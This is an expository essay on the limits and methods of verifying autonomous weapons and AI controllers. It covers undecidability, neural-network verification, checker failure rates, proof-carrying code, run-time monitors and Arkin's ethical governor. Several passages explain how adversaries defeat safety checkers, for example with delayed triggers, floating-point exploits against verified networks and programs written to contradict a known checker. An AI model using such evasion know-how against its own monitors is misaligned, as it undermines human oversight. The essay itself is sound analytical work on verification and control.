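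They apply the same idea to Turing machines, where a disturbance affects the distant parts of the tape. As *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) explains, the disturbed machine is reliable only within *n* squares of its head, and a larger *n* means a smaller disturbance. Everything further away may change at any time, so an observer needs to track only the squares near the head to work out what the machine might do. For each *n* this leaves finitely many cases, and she can check them all. If the machine can't accept its input at some level of disturbance, she will eventually find out by trying *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

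If a hybrid system stays in a limited region, the inspector can similarly divide that region into small cells, because the disturbance blurs the differences within each cell. The inspector can then confirm safety, which simulation alone cannot do. To check a system, the inspector alternates between simulating it without disturbance to look for harm and trying smaller and smaller disturbances to find one under which harm is impossible. One of these searches succeeds if the system is robust, meaning that it either causes harm without any disturbance or remains safe under all sufficiently small ones. Reachability is therefore decidable for robust systems, as *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports for large classes of systems, including those that Asarin and Bouajjani studied.

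If the system is not robust, both searches go on forever. The inspector also can't identify these systems beforehand, because no algorithm can always tell whether a system is robust. Suppose one could. The two searches would then decide whether a robust system causes harm. A system that is not robust would be harmless when undisturbed, since any system that causes harm without a disturbance counts as robust. Reachability would therefore be decidable for all systems, which it isn't.

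But an inspector has little reason to want a correct verdict on a system that isn't robust. She would be right to reject it, because it is safe only as long as nothing disturbs it, and no real weapon operates without disturbance.

In 2012, in work on what they called delta-decidability, Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke turned this idea into a procedure that always finishes. The user chooses a tolerance δ, such as a millimetre, and sets limits on the quantities involved and the length of the run. The procedure then returns one of two answers: harm is impossible in the model as written, or harm is possible in a version that differs from the model by at most δ. In borderline cases both answers are true, and the procedure may return either. Because it doesn't have to separate cases that differ by less than the tolerance, it avoids the comparisons of real numbers that no algorithm can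 always carry out. It never reports that a harmful model is safe, but it may flag a safe model that a change of at most δ would make harmful.

Not every kind of disturbance has this effect. In 2000 Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin studied systems that accept or reject whole bundles of neighbouring trajectories rather than single ones. According to the survey, major undecidability results still hold in their model. The survey also describes a 2007 proof by Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu that certain differential equations can simulate Turing machines despite small errors.

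The equations of Graça and colleagues work in an unbounded space. If a whole number represents the tape, rounding recovers it as long as the errors stay below, say, a quarter, but the number grows as the tape fills up. A drone that stored this number in its position would have to fly ever further away to remember more. If it stays within a region 100 kilometres across and can control its position to the millimetre, each coordinate has about 10⁸ distinguishable values, or 27 binary digits of memory. All three coordinates together can store about 80 binary digits, enough for ten letters of ordinary computer text. The drone could gain memory by leaving marks on the ground or storing data on other computers, but the total would still be finite.

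The physical surroundings therefore restore the unlimited case only if there is unlimited precision or unlimited space. They still make checking harder, because the inspector has to consider the motion as well as the program. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists reachability as undecidable in general and decidable for robust systems. If the system is robust enough that fairly coarse precision settles the question, and the equations are easy to compute, the problem is in PSPACE, which makes it comparable in difficulty to checking a digital program with limited memory.

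### Neural networks

In many modern robots, part of the control program comes from training rather than from a programmer. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, and in the simplest case they stay fixed afterwards.

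Learned controllers are often easier to judge than hand-written ones as far as decidability is concerned, even though nobody wrote down what their weights mean. A network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers always finishes and uses a fixed amount of memory. A camera image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey is one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, so one could in principle test the network on all of them.

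The question is decidable even if the inputs and weights are exact real or rational numbers, as long as simple inequalities can describe the forbidden outputs. Each neuron is either on, when its sum is positive, or off. For a given pattern of on and off neurons, the network just multiplies and adds, and a standard method called linear programming quickly finds out whether any input with that pattern leads to a forbidden output. A network with *k* neurons has at most 2ᵏ patterns, so a checker can go through them one by one. With 300 neurons there may be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, though many can never occur.

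In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. A harmful input can be checked quickly once found, but every known method for finding one, or proving that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in the proof in 2021. They also showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three different values.

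Katz and colleagues nevertheless checked 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and receives five numbers that describe where another aircraft is and how both are moving. It then scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One property was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" never crosses a certain threshold. The program proved several such properties for every input in the specified range, which testing could not have done.

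Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft ever collide depends on a long series of instructions and on how the aircraft move between them. The network therefore has to be analysed as the digital part of a hybrid system, and a checker must track all the positions that might result from each instruction. To save time, such checkers usually overestimate the set of possible positions a little at each step, and these errors can build up until the checker can no longer prove that a safe system is safe.

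Checkers have improved a great deal since 2017. Developers compare them every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, whose 2025 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. For some images, the best checkers have been able to determine whether a small change to the image can alter VGG-16's classification of it, which is a very narrow question. Nothing comparable exists for large language models, which have hundreds of billions of weights. The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because a narrow question about a big network can be easier to answer than a broad question about a small one.

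A proof about exact numbers may also fail to hold for the network that runs on the computer, which rounds every result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed inputs that fooled networks a checker had declared safe against such inputs. The checker had not properly accounted for rounding errors. Checking the rounded arithmetic itself avoids this problem but often takes more computation. So finite precision guarantees that the question is decidable, but it can make the question harder to answer in practice.

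Some networks feed their results back into themselves, which lets them remember earlier inputs. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such a network can simulate any Turing machine with fewer than a thousand neurons, if it calculates with unlimited precision. The digits of the neurons' values store the contents of the tape, as the imaginary drone's position did. With 32 digits per value, a thousand neurons can store only 32,000 digits, so the harm problem is decidable again.

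A controller that keeps learning in the field has much more memory than that, because its weights also change. If VGG-16 kept learning with 32 digits per weight, its state would have more than four billion digits. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for machines with unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next self-modification. This result does not apply to a learning network of fixed size, because its learning rule is part of a finite program. But a proof about today's weights doesn't cover next month's unless it also covers the learning rule. The inspector could avoid the problem by requiring that the weights stay fixed after approval.

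Even with fixed weights, someone still has to write a specification. The ACAS Xu properties are easy to state as inequalities because they are about distances and speeds. In the competition, the image already has a label, and the checker examines only its close neighbours. For a weapon that must not fire on a vehicle with a red cross, the specification would have to pick out, from the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, the ones that show such a vehicle. Nobody knows how to write this as a list of inequalities, which is why engineers train a network to recognise the vehicles.

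## How often the undecidable cases arise

In the Darmstadt argument, solving the harm problem requires a correct answer in every case. A robot that misjudges one program in a billion doesn't meet that requirement but might still be useful to an army, so the argument's practical importance depends on how many cases a good checker would fail on. Englert and colleagues leave this open. They point out that the question is hard even to state, because there are infinitely many programs and "most" of them could mean many things.

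The usual approach is to group programs by length. Each group is finite, so a checker's failure rate for that length can be defined as the share of programs on which it gives a wrong answer or none. One can then ask whether this rate approaches zero as programs get longer.

How often undecidable cases arise depends on the encoding, the way texts represent programs. In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) illustrates this with an invented language called SpaciousC++. If the first half of a text consists of spaces, the computer runs it as an ordinary C++ program. Otherwise the program stops at once. SpaciousC++ can do everything C++ can, but hardly any long program starts with that many spaces. A checker that only looks for the spaces therefore almost always succeeds, even though it can't judge any ordinary C++ program, and Valmari calls this an anomaly.

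### Machines that fall off the tape

A well-known theorem has the same weakness. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, which first appeared in a journal in 2006, study Turing machines whose tape has a left end. If the head tries to move left from the first square, it falls off and the computation ends. They prove that a simple checker can tell for almost all of these machines whether they halt on a blank tape:

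1. Choose the rules of a machine with *n* states at random. If *n* is large, the machine will almost certainly enter a new state at each of its first few steps, because there are so many to choose from.
2. The rule for a new state is as likely to move the head left as right. At first, the head therefore moves as if someone were tossing a coin at every step.
3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a random walk, starting at the left end, eventually falls off with probability 1.
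4. So if *n* is large enough, nearly all machines fall off the tape before they repeat a state. The checker runs each machine for at most *n* steps, reports what happened if it halted or fell off, and abstains if it repeated a state.

The checker's failure rate approaches zero, but only because nearly all the machines run off the end of the tape before they compute anything interesting. The proof doesn't work for a tape that is endless in both directions, since the head can't fall off. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that about 13.5% of machines are easy to judge, because those machines have no rule that leads to the halting state. They leave open whether an algorithm could judge a majority, and call it "unsatisfactory" that their theorem depends on the model.

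### Languages with fewer wasted texts

Ziegler, who later co-wrote the Darmstadt paper, tried to exclude such anomalies with Köhler and Schindelhauer in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* (2005). They chose BF, a tiny programming language with six commands and a pair of brackets for loops. If every string of these eight symbols counts as a program, and strings with mismatched brackets count as never stopping, the halting problem again becomes nearly trivial. The share of correctly bracketed strings shrinks towards zero as strings get longer, so a checker that always answers "never stops" is almost always right.

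They therefore counted only the correct programs. In this encoding, every program has many copies that do the same thing, because one can precede it with a loop that never runs and put any other program inside that loop. For a program with *m* symbols, at least one in 8ᵐ⁺² programs of every sufficiently greater length is such a copy.

When a copy of the program D from the halting proof runs on its own text, it defeats the checker just as D does, so the failure rate can't fall below the share of these copies, which is above zero. Köhler and colleagues prove something stronger for the halting problem with arbitrary inputs. Every checker that always answers has a failure rate of at least some positive constant, the same for all checkers, at infinitely many program lengths. But for any positive rate, however small, some checker fails no more often than that at infinitely many lengths. The failure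 rate of a very good checker therefore goes up and down forever as programs get longer.

Valmari proves a similar result for comment-free C++ programs with input files, allowing checkers to abstain. His proof gives a value for the fixed share that depends on the length of one particular program. If that program is 1,000 characters long, the share is about 10⁻²⁴¹¹. A checker could fail that often without anyone ever coming across a case. He also shows that the proportion of these programs that stop on their inputs doesn't approach any limit, so there is no definite percentage that stop.

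### Two million random programs

These theorems describe what happens as programs get longer. Pérez-Acle instead counted failures among short programs. His programs run on a simple machine that stores whole numbers in a few registers. Their instructions can copy a number, add or subtract 1, compare, jump to another line, publish a value, return an answer, or perform a forbidden action. He generated 200,000 random programs for each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in total. A program was unsafe if it ever performed the forbidden action.

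Only about 1.6% of the programs, or roughly 35,000, were unsafe. He then tested how many of these a checker would miss if it ran each program for a fixed number of steps and cleared it if it hadn't reached the forbidden instruction. With 8 steps, the checker missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24, which may need more than 8 steps just to reach the forbidden instruction. With 32 steps, it missed at most 0.2% at any program length, and with 128 it missed none.

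He also ran all 483,641 valid programs that have up to four instructions and use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe one performed the forbidden action by step 6, so a test of 8 steps made no mistakes.

The results depend on the rule as well as the programs. Pérez-Acle also tested whether the values a program publishes depend on a secret. Longer tests did not eliminate the errors for this rule, and even after 4,096 steps the test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret. These programs published the same endless sequence whatever the secret was, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so at any given moment the output for one secret was longer than the output for another.

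Short tests for the forbidden action may work so well partly because random programs rarely do one thing for long and then change their behaviour. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) reports a result by Cristian Calude and Michael Stay that most programs either stop quickly or never stop. This would support the explanation, but Valmari points out that the result relies on giving long running times very little weight.

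Pérez-Acle warns that his simulations don't estimate how real AI systems behave or how common hostile programs are, and that choosing programs differently would give different rates. He also excluded programs from the error counts if he could not establish whether they were safe. This is reasonable, because he had no correct answer to compare with the test's verdict, but the counts therefore leave out the programs that were hardest to judge.

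### Five states and six

Researchers have determined whether every program halts in one small class, the five-state machines of the busy beaver problem. Some of these machines were still unresolved when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote about them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Busy Beaver Challenge settled them all.

There are nearly 17 trillion such machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in rules that they never use. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789 machines to judge. The researchers wrote a series of programs that each recognised certain kinds of machines that halt or run forever. Most of these programs looked for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and that the machine can never leave. Finding such a set proves that the machine never halts.

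In the end, 13 machines, about one in 14 million, needed individual proofs. One of them enters an endless loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. When about 30 machines were still unresolved, *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proved that another of the 13 never halts. The computer-checked version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

People had been pessimistic about such problems before. Blanchard and colleagues quote Tibor Radó, who invented the busy beaver problem and in 1963 called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution for four states in 1983, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five. A program that no current checker can judge may therefore be easy to judge later, although that doesn't help an inspector who has to decide now.

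The six-state problem is much harder and still open. The current record holder halts after more steps than the value of a tower of powers of two (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. No test run could reveal that this machine halts. Blanchard and colleagues also mention six-state machines whose behaviour is unknown and seems to depend on difficult mathematics. With 25 states, one can build a machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. With 748 states, one can build a machine that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

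The hard cases may be rare, but they are not necessarily long or complicated, and anyone can copy one from a published list.

### Programs that people write for a purpose

Weapon makers do not choose their software at random, so the success of checkers on real code is better evidence than results about random programs. One kind of checker, a termination prover, tries to prove that other programs always stop. It typically looks for a quantity that gets smaller every time a loop repeats and can't go below zero. For example, a loop that removes one item from a list on each pass must end, because the list keeps getting shorter.

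In 2006 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented Terminator, a prover that could analyse programs of more than 20,000 lines. They tried it on Windows device drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware such as printers. A driver that never finishes responding can freeze the computer. Another Microsoft tool, SLAM, checked whether a driver could ever call the operating system's functions in a forbidden way. This check is essentially the harm problem, with the forbidden call as the marked instruction.

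Such tools can run out of time, stop without an answer, or raise false alarms. They also fail on some very short programs, such as one that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody knows whether this program stops for every starting number. But programmers rarely write a loop like this by accident. They usually have a reason to expect that their loops will end, and the tool only has to find that reason.

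The rarity of undecidable cases is a fairly strong reply to the Darmstadt argument when a manufacturer wants its own weapon to pass inspection, but a much weaker one when the programmer wants to deceive the checker.

### Programs that an enemy writes

Fred Cohen, an early computer virus researcher, examined this problem in the 1980s. He defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. No detector can always tell whether a program is a virus, because someone could write a program that behaves like the contrary robot and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless. So every detector must miss some viruses, raise some false alarms, or sometimes fail to answer.

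Antivirus software is useful anyway, because it catches many viruses that people have actually written. But its success rate on known viruses doesn't reliably predict its success on new ones, because virus writers can buy the software, test their programs on it, and keep changing them until it no longer detects them.

Pérez-Acle compared random programs with programs written against a particular checker. He took eight checkers and had a generator write a program to contradict each one, for eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the program for the entire time limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated the program for half the limit and one that searched the text for the forbidden action, were wrong every time. Among random programs, by contrast, a 128-step test had missed no unsafe programs.

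An enemy has to know how the checker works to write such a program. An army could keep its checker secret, but spies might steal it, and Englert and colleagues mention a principle from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. If the checker only runs tests, the enemy doesn't need the details, because a program that waits a month before doing harm will pass any test that simulates a week.

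Englert and colleagues give several examples of code that stays hidden until something triggers it. The Michelangelo virus became active only on a certain date. Surveillance software developed for the German authorities contained functions that would have violated the constitution if anyone had activated them. Englert and colleagues also imagine a defence ministry that orders a new generation of networked weapons, which depend completely on their computers and have no manual mode. Many of the components come from a single foreign company. The ministry might want to check all the software in these components for sabotage, but Englert and colleagues say Proposition 10 makes this impossible.

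But the proposition doesn't show that the ministry would miss the sabotage in these particular components. The Michelangelo virus, for example, was not hard to judge from its code, which compared the date with a fixed one. Real saboteurs have little need for undecidable problems. They can hide a few harmful lines among millions of harmless ones, or disguise them as an ordinary programming error, and rely on the inspector to run out of time.

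A low failure rate among random programs is therefore almost no evidence about an enemy's code, because an enemy deliberately tries to produce a failure and needs only one program that gets through. But a sound checker never clears a harmful program, however cleverly written, so the most an enemy can achieve is to make the checker abstain.

But an enemy can also exploit abstentions. In the Darmstadt story about road convoys, the terrorists could install a program in thousands of ordinary cars that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and crashes the car if it finds one. Unless someone proves the conjecture, a drone with a sound checker could not clear any of these cars, even if none of them would ever crash. The terrorists could then make the share of hard cases on the road as high as they wanted.

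## What a checker can still establish

A checker can abstain on the terrorists' Goldbach cars without making a mistake. Premise 4 of the Darmstadt argument doesn't allow abstention, because it requires a correct verdict on every program. But an inspector who approves weapons doesn't have to meet that requirement. She can refuse any program she can't clear, and the manufacturer can submit a simpler one.

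A sound checker never clears a harmful program, and a complete checker clears every safe one. These are the possible results for a single program:

| Result | If the program is safe | If the program is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | Correct; a complete checker always gives this verdict | Wrong; a sound checker never gives this verdict |
| "Harmful" | False alarm; a safe program stays out of use | Correct |
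| Abstains | A safe program stays out of use | A harmful program stays out of use |

Proposition 10 rules out an algorithm that always gives the correct one of two verdicts. The proof depends on the algorithm giving a verdict on the engineer's switch software, so a checker that abstains on that software does not contradict the proposition.

The railway story makes abstaining look worse than it needs to be, because the robot must make a single decision about whether to release the engineer and whether to install her control. If it could release her without installing the control, an innocent engineer would lose the sale but go free. A guilty one would go free too, but her software would never direct a trolley.

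Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, however, because a checker that abstains on every program is sound. It must also clear the programs that people need.

### What a gatekeeper must admit

Pérez-Acle turns this into a precise condition. Let *P* be the set of programs that obey a rule, *O* the programs in *P* that a gatekeeper must admit, and *A* the programs it admits. The gatekeeper succeeds if *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*, meaning that it admits every program in *O* and none outside *P*. It may admit or refuse the harmless programs outside *O*.

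A gatekeeper that must always reach a decision can succeed exactly when some decidable set *A* fits between *O* and *P*. If it may keep programs waiting forever, a semi-decidable *A* is enough. Both claims hold because the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set, and an algorithm that recognises such a set can serve as the gatekeeper.

If the gatekeeper has to admit every safe program, *O* equals *P* and *A* must equal both. This is impossible for the harm problem, since the set of safe programs is not even semi-decidable. But an army doesn't need to admit every safe program, only a few that fly its drones. Pérez-Acle gives a deliberately trivial example of obligations that a gatekeeper can meet, which is to admit all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. These programs are all harmless, and anyone can recognise them from their text.

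The condition specifies when a suitable list exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. If an army needs ten particular programs and all ten are safe, a list of those ten satisfies the condition, but whoever draws up the list still has to know that the programs are safe.

A crude list of safe systems can also exclude many that are safe. Pérez-Acle examined every system of one simple kind with three, four or five states, all small enough to classify exactly. A list that admitted only systems with no forbidden action contained 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but 47.3% of those with five. The other safe systems included the forbidden action but could never reach it. For weapons this list would be useless, because it would exclude every program with a command to fire. A useful checker has to establish that a program containing a dangerous command executes it only under the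 right conditions.

### Restricted programming languages

Programmers can make programs easier to check by using fewer of their language's features. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten rules for safety-critical code. They forbid recursion, require a fixed upper limit on every loop that is supposed to end, and forbid allocating memory after startup.

The engineer's switch software breaks these rules because its simulation of *B* runs longer on longer inputs. If she had to limit the simulation to a million steps, a trap at step five billion could never go off, and a single test with a long input would expose any trap within the limit. But a controller repeats its whole program for as long as the machine is on, so she might continue the simulation from one round to the next. Fixed memory limits how far the simulation can get, but that limit may be more steps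 than anyone could test.

Linux uses a checker of this kind for eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the core of a running operating system. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, and until 2019 it rejected every program with a loop. Programmers tolerate these limits because the jobs are small, such as counting network messages.

Some useful programs are awkward or impossible to write in a restricted language. For example, a programmer may not know in advance how many alternatives a route planner will have to try. Holzmann's rules require the programmer to choose a limit and decide what the vehicle does when the planner reaches it.

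### Static analysis

A static analysis examines a program before the program runs, and the analysis always finishes. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider show in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that such an analysis can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, the analysis has to enforce a stricter one. It could, for example, replace "the program eventually stops" with "the program stops within 100 steps", which is decidable but excludes the many programs that stop later.

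A more useful way of being too strict is to calculate with ranges instead of exact values. If a speed lies between 0 and 10 and the program adds 5, the analyser records that the result lies between 5 and 15. When two branches of the program meet, it keeps a range that covers the values from both. If a range keeps growing from one round of a loop to the next, the analyser switches to a much wider range so that it doesn't follow the loop forever. The ranges always include every value that can occur, so if none of them includes a forbidden value, the program is safe.

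The ranges an analyser computes may also include values that cannot occur. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1 and the program divides by *x·x* + 1. A simple analyser multiplies the two ranges as if the factors were unrelated, so it computes a range of −1 to 1 for *x·x*. This gives the divisor a range of 0 to 2, and the analyser warns of a possible division by zero, although the divisor is never less than 1.

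Patrick Cousot, Radhia Cousot and colleagues in Paris built the analyser Astrée on this principle. It checks for errors such as division by zero, numbers too large for their storage space, and access to memory outside an array. In November 2003 it analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. It proved that none of these errors could occur and raised no false alarms. Airbus then used it for the A380 before its first flight in 2005.

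The same task is undecidable for C programs in general, but the designers had tailored Astrée to one family of programs, which did not use recursion or request memory while running. An earlier version had raised more than a thousand false alarms, which the designers eliminated by adding methods for the calculations that caused them. The proof covers only the listed errors, such as division by zero, so software that passes can still fly an aircraft into a mountain.

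### Proofs that come with the code

Finding a proof of safety is often hard, but checking one is easy. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in proof-carrying code, where the supplier of a program has to supply the proof as well:

1. The recipient publishes a safety rule.
2. The supplier sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The recipient's computer works out from the program's text which statement the proof has to establish. The supplier therefore can't substitute an easier one.
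4. The computer checks every step of the proof and runs the program only if the proof is correct.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select messages from a network. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed.

If the railway had such a rule, the engineer would have to prove that her software contains no traps, and the robot would not have to search for them. She chose the software, so she could choose a program for which she has a proof. As long as the proof system and the checker were sound, she could not produce a valid proof for a malicious program. The Darmstadt paper itself proposes making such proofs mandatory. The rule would also exclude every safe program whose supplier can't find a proof, including the Goldbach program if the conjecture is true.

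Proofs can also come from the way a system is built. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components proven to have a property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that provably have the property. For example, one layer of a neural network always finishes its calculation, so any finite stack of layers does too.

Their method works only for properties that programs keep when they are combined. Two launch programs that each fire at most one missile can together fire two. Programs that always finish can also easily be combined into one that may never stop, such as a program that calls a network repeatedly until the network gives a certain output. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of rounds, though this cuts off some calculations that needed longer.

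These methods used to be limited to small programs because finding proofs took so much labour. In 2009, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years.

Language models have begun to change this. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. The models they tested succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic prover, but on only 27% in Lean, where they had to write out more of the proof. Most of these tasks were far smaller than a weapon's control program. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger experiment. His colleague Kim Morrison had used the language model Claude to rewrite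 zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and to prove that decompressing a compressed file restores the original.

Nobody has to trust the model, because a small conventional program checks its proof. The engineer from the railway story could also use a model, but it would not help her pass off malicious software. However, the checker cannot determine whether the specification expresses what people want. If a model also writes the specification, someone has to read it carefully.

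### Run-time monitors

All the methods so far check a program before it runs. A run-time monitor checks each step as the program runs and blocks a forbidden action just before it happens. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that do this by terminating the program. One of its example rules is that a program may not send messages after it has read a certain file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read the file. If it has, the monitor terminates the program when it next tries to send a message.

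Such a monitor can enforce rules that no checker can decide in advance. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider give the example of a rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk from which the computer starts. Deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever do so is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor only has to stop the program when it is about to write there.

Real railways have used the same principle since the nineteenth century. An interlocking physically or electrically prevents the points from moving when a route is not safe. If the Darmstadt railway fitted one to its rusted switch, the engineer could install whatever software she liked. Even if her trap went off at step 5,000, the interlocking would keep the trolley off the closed track, so nobody would need to answer the undecidable question of whether the trap would ever go off.

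Interlockings work because there is one dangerous command, it passes through one place, and blocking it is safe. Without these conditions, a monitor can fail. For example, Hamlen and colleagues describe a monitor that can only terminate a program. It can't enforce a rule that the program must keep running, because terminating the program would break that rule.

A monitor can also detect a violation too late. In one example, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. A program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another, and then the first program uses it again. The monitor detects this, but both programs already have the resource. To prevent it, the monitor would have had to determine, when the first program signaled, whether that program would ever use the resource again, which is undecidable.

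Another option is to change the program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must behave as if a certain secret file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this rule, because detecting a breach may require comparing two endless runs. But the program can be rewritten so that it always receives a list of files that omits the secret one. This stops programs from reacting to the file without changing the behavior of those that would have ignored it. In his dissertation, Hamlen built a rewriting system for Microsoft's .NET platform that also formally proves that the rewritten code obeys the rule.

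Melo and colleagues propose a related filter for AI models. A judge function checks every output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fallback output that the judge is known to accept. The resulting system is aligned by construction, whatever the model does, provided that the model always finishes. The filter makes the system slower and sometimes replaces a good answer with a useless one. It also requires an acceptable fallback for every input. Doing nothing may be acceptable for a drone over a battlefield, but not for Fox's bus, which would then go off a bluff.

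### A helicopter and a robot beside a hole

The most impressive evidence from military machines comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the American defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. Its engineers rebuilt the software of vehicles including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4 to separate the parts of its mission computer. According to seL4's proof, a program in one part can interfere with another part only through channels the designers provided.

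In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks to attack the helicopter. The team started with access to one part of the computer but failed to reach the flight controls from there. During a flight test in Arizona in February 2017, hostile camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer and disabled some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely.

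The tests give evidence that the real machine matches the mathematical model, a point where proofs are vulnerable. They also show that one needn't verify everything. The camera software could have had any flaw, because the separation didn't depend on it. But HACMS was about keeping intruders out of the controls, and it didn't address whether a helicopter under its owner's control would attack the right people.

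Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield came closer to that question in 2015. They studied a small wheeled robot that uses a built-in simulator to predict the consequences of each possible action. In Winfield's laboratory, a second robot stood in for a human about to fall into a hole, and the first could prevent the fall by getting in the way. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, which examines every state a model can reach, to verify that the part of the program that chooses among the actions always picked one with the least bad predicted outcome. The program used a fixed ranking that treated harm to a human as worse than damage to the robot.

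The robot predicts harm without solving an undecidable problem because it simulates only a few actions for a few seconds each. However, the proof covers only the robot's choice, not the accuracy of its predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the human will stop at the edge, the robot will do nothing, which is the correct choice given that prediction.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The proposal that the Darmstadt authors had in view has the same structure. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, named after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine, sits between a weapon's control program and its actuators. Whenever the program proposes a lethal action, the governor suppresses it unless it passes a series of tests:

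1. The perception system reports what it has found, such as that the target is an enemy convoy or that a hospital is nearby, with a measure of its certainty. If the target's identity is not certain enough, the weapon does not fire.
2. The governor compares the reports with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the action would violate any of them, the governor suppresses it.
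3. At least one rule must require an attack on this kind of target. If none does, the governor suppresses the action even though nothing prohibits it.
4. The governor searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that avoids prohibited damage and keeps civilian casualties low in relation to the target's military importance. If it finds none, the weapon does not fire.

Arkin's group tested a prototype of the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and its control program orders an attack. The governor blocks the attack because a rule prohibits attacks near cultural landmarks, and a cemetery counts as one.

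The governor judges one proposed action at a time, by looking up a finite number of rules and trying a limited number of options. It never has to predict what an arbitrary program will do, so the halting problem does not arise. If every command to fire goes through the governor, the control program can't fire without passing the tests, even if that program is undecidable, learned or malicious. An inspector could verify this arrangement much as she could verify that a red-cross test precedes every command to fire. Englert and colleagues' theorem therefore gives no reason to think such a governor can't work as designed.

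A checker can establish that the software follows its design, but not that the design is good enough. In a second scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor rejects release positions that would damage either building and finds one that spares both, but the bomb may still kill the people in the taxi. The governor accepts this because it uses a table that permits some collateral damage for a target of this importance. Arkin's group invented the table's figures for the demonstration. A perfect proof of the governor's software would confirm only that it applies the table correctly.

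Noto La Diega (2018) objects to this kind of rule in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. A programmer could write a rule that lets a weapon attack a terrorist if fewer than ten children are nearby, but nobody has the authority to decide once and for all that attacking a terrorist justifies the deaths of nine children. Formal verification can't resolve this objection, but it requires someone to write the number down, where others can see it and object.

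The governor seems to have remained a research project. When asked whether the Pentagon would use it, Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman, "You have to ask them", though he thought the Pentagon might be interested in further research.

### What the sensors report

Every test in the governor relies on what the perception system reports. If that system mistakes a wedding party for a group of soldiers, the prohibitions on attacking civilians aren't triggered, and the governor permits the attack. This would not invalidate a proof that the governor never permits an attack on people reported as civilians.

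The certainty threshold reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. Suppose a weapon fires only if it is at least 95% certain that its target is a combatant. Even if its certainty estimates are accurate, up to one in twenty of its targets may be civilians. If the estimates are too high, as they often are in unfamiliar surroundings, the share of civilians will be larger, and checking the governor's logic will not reveal this.

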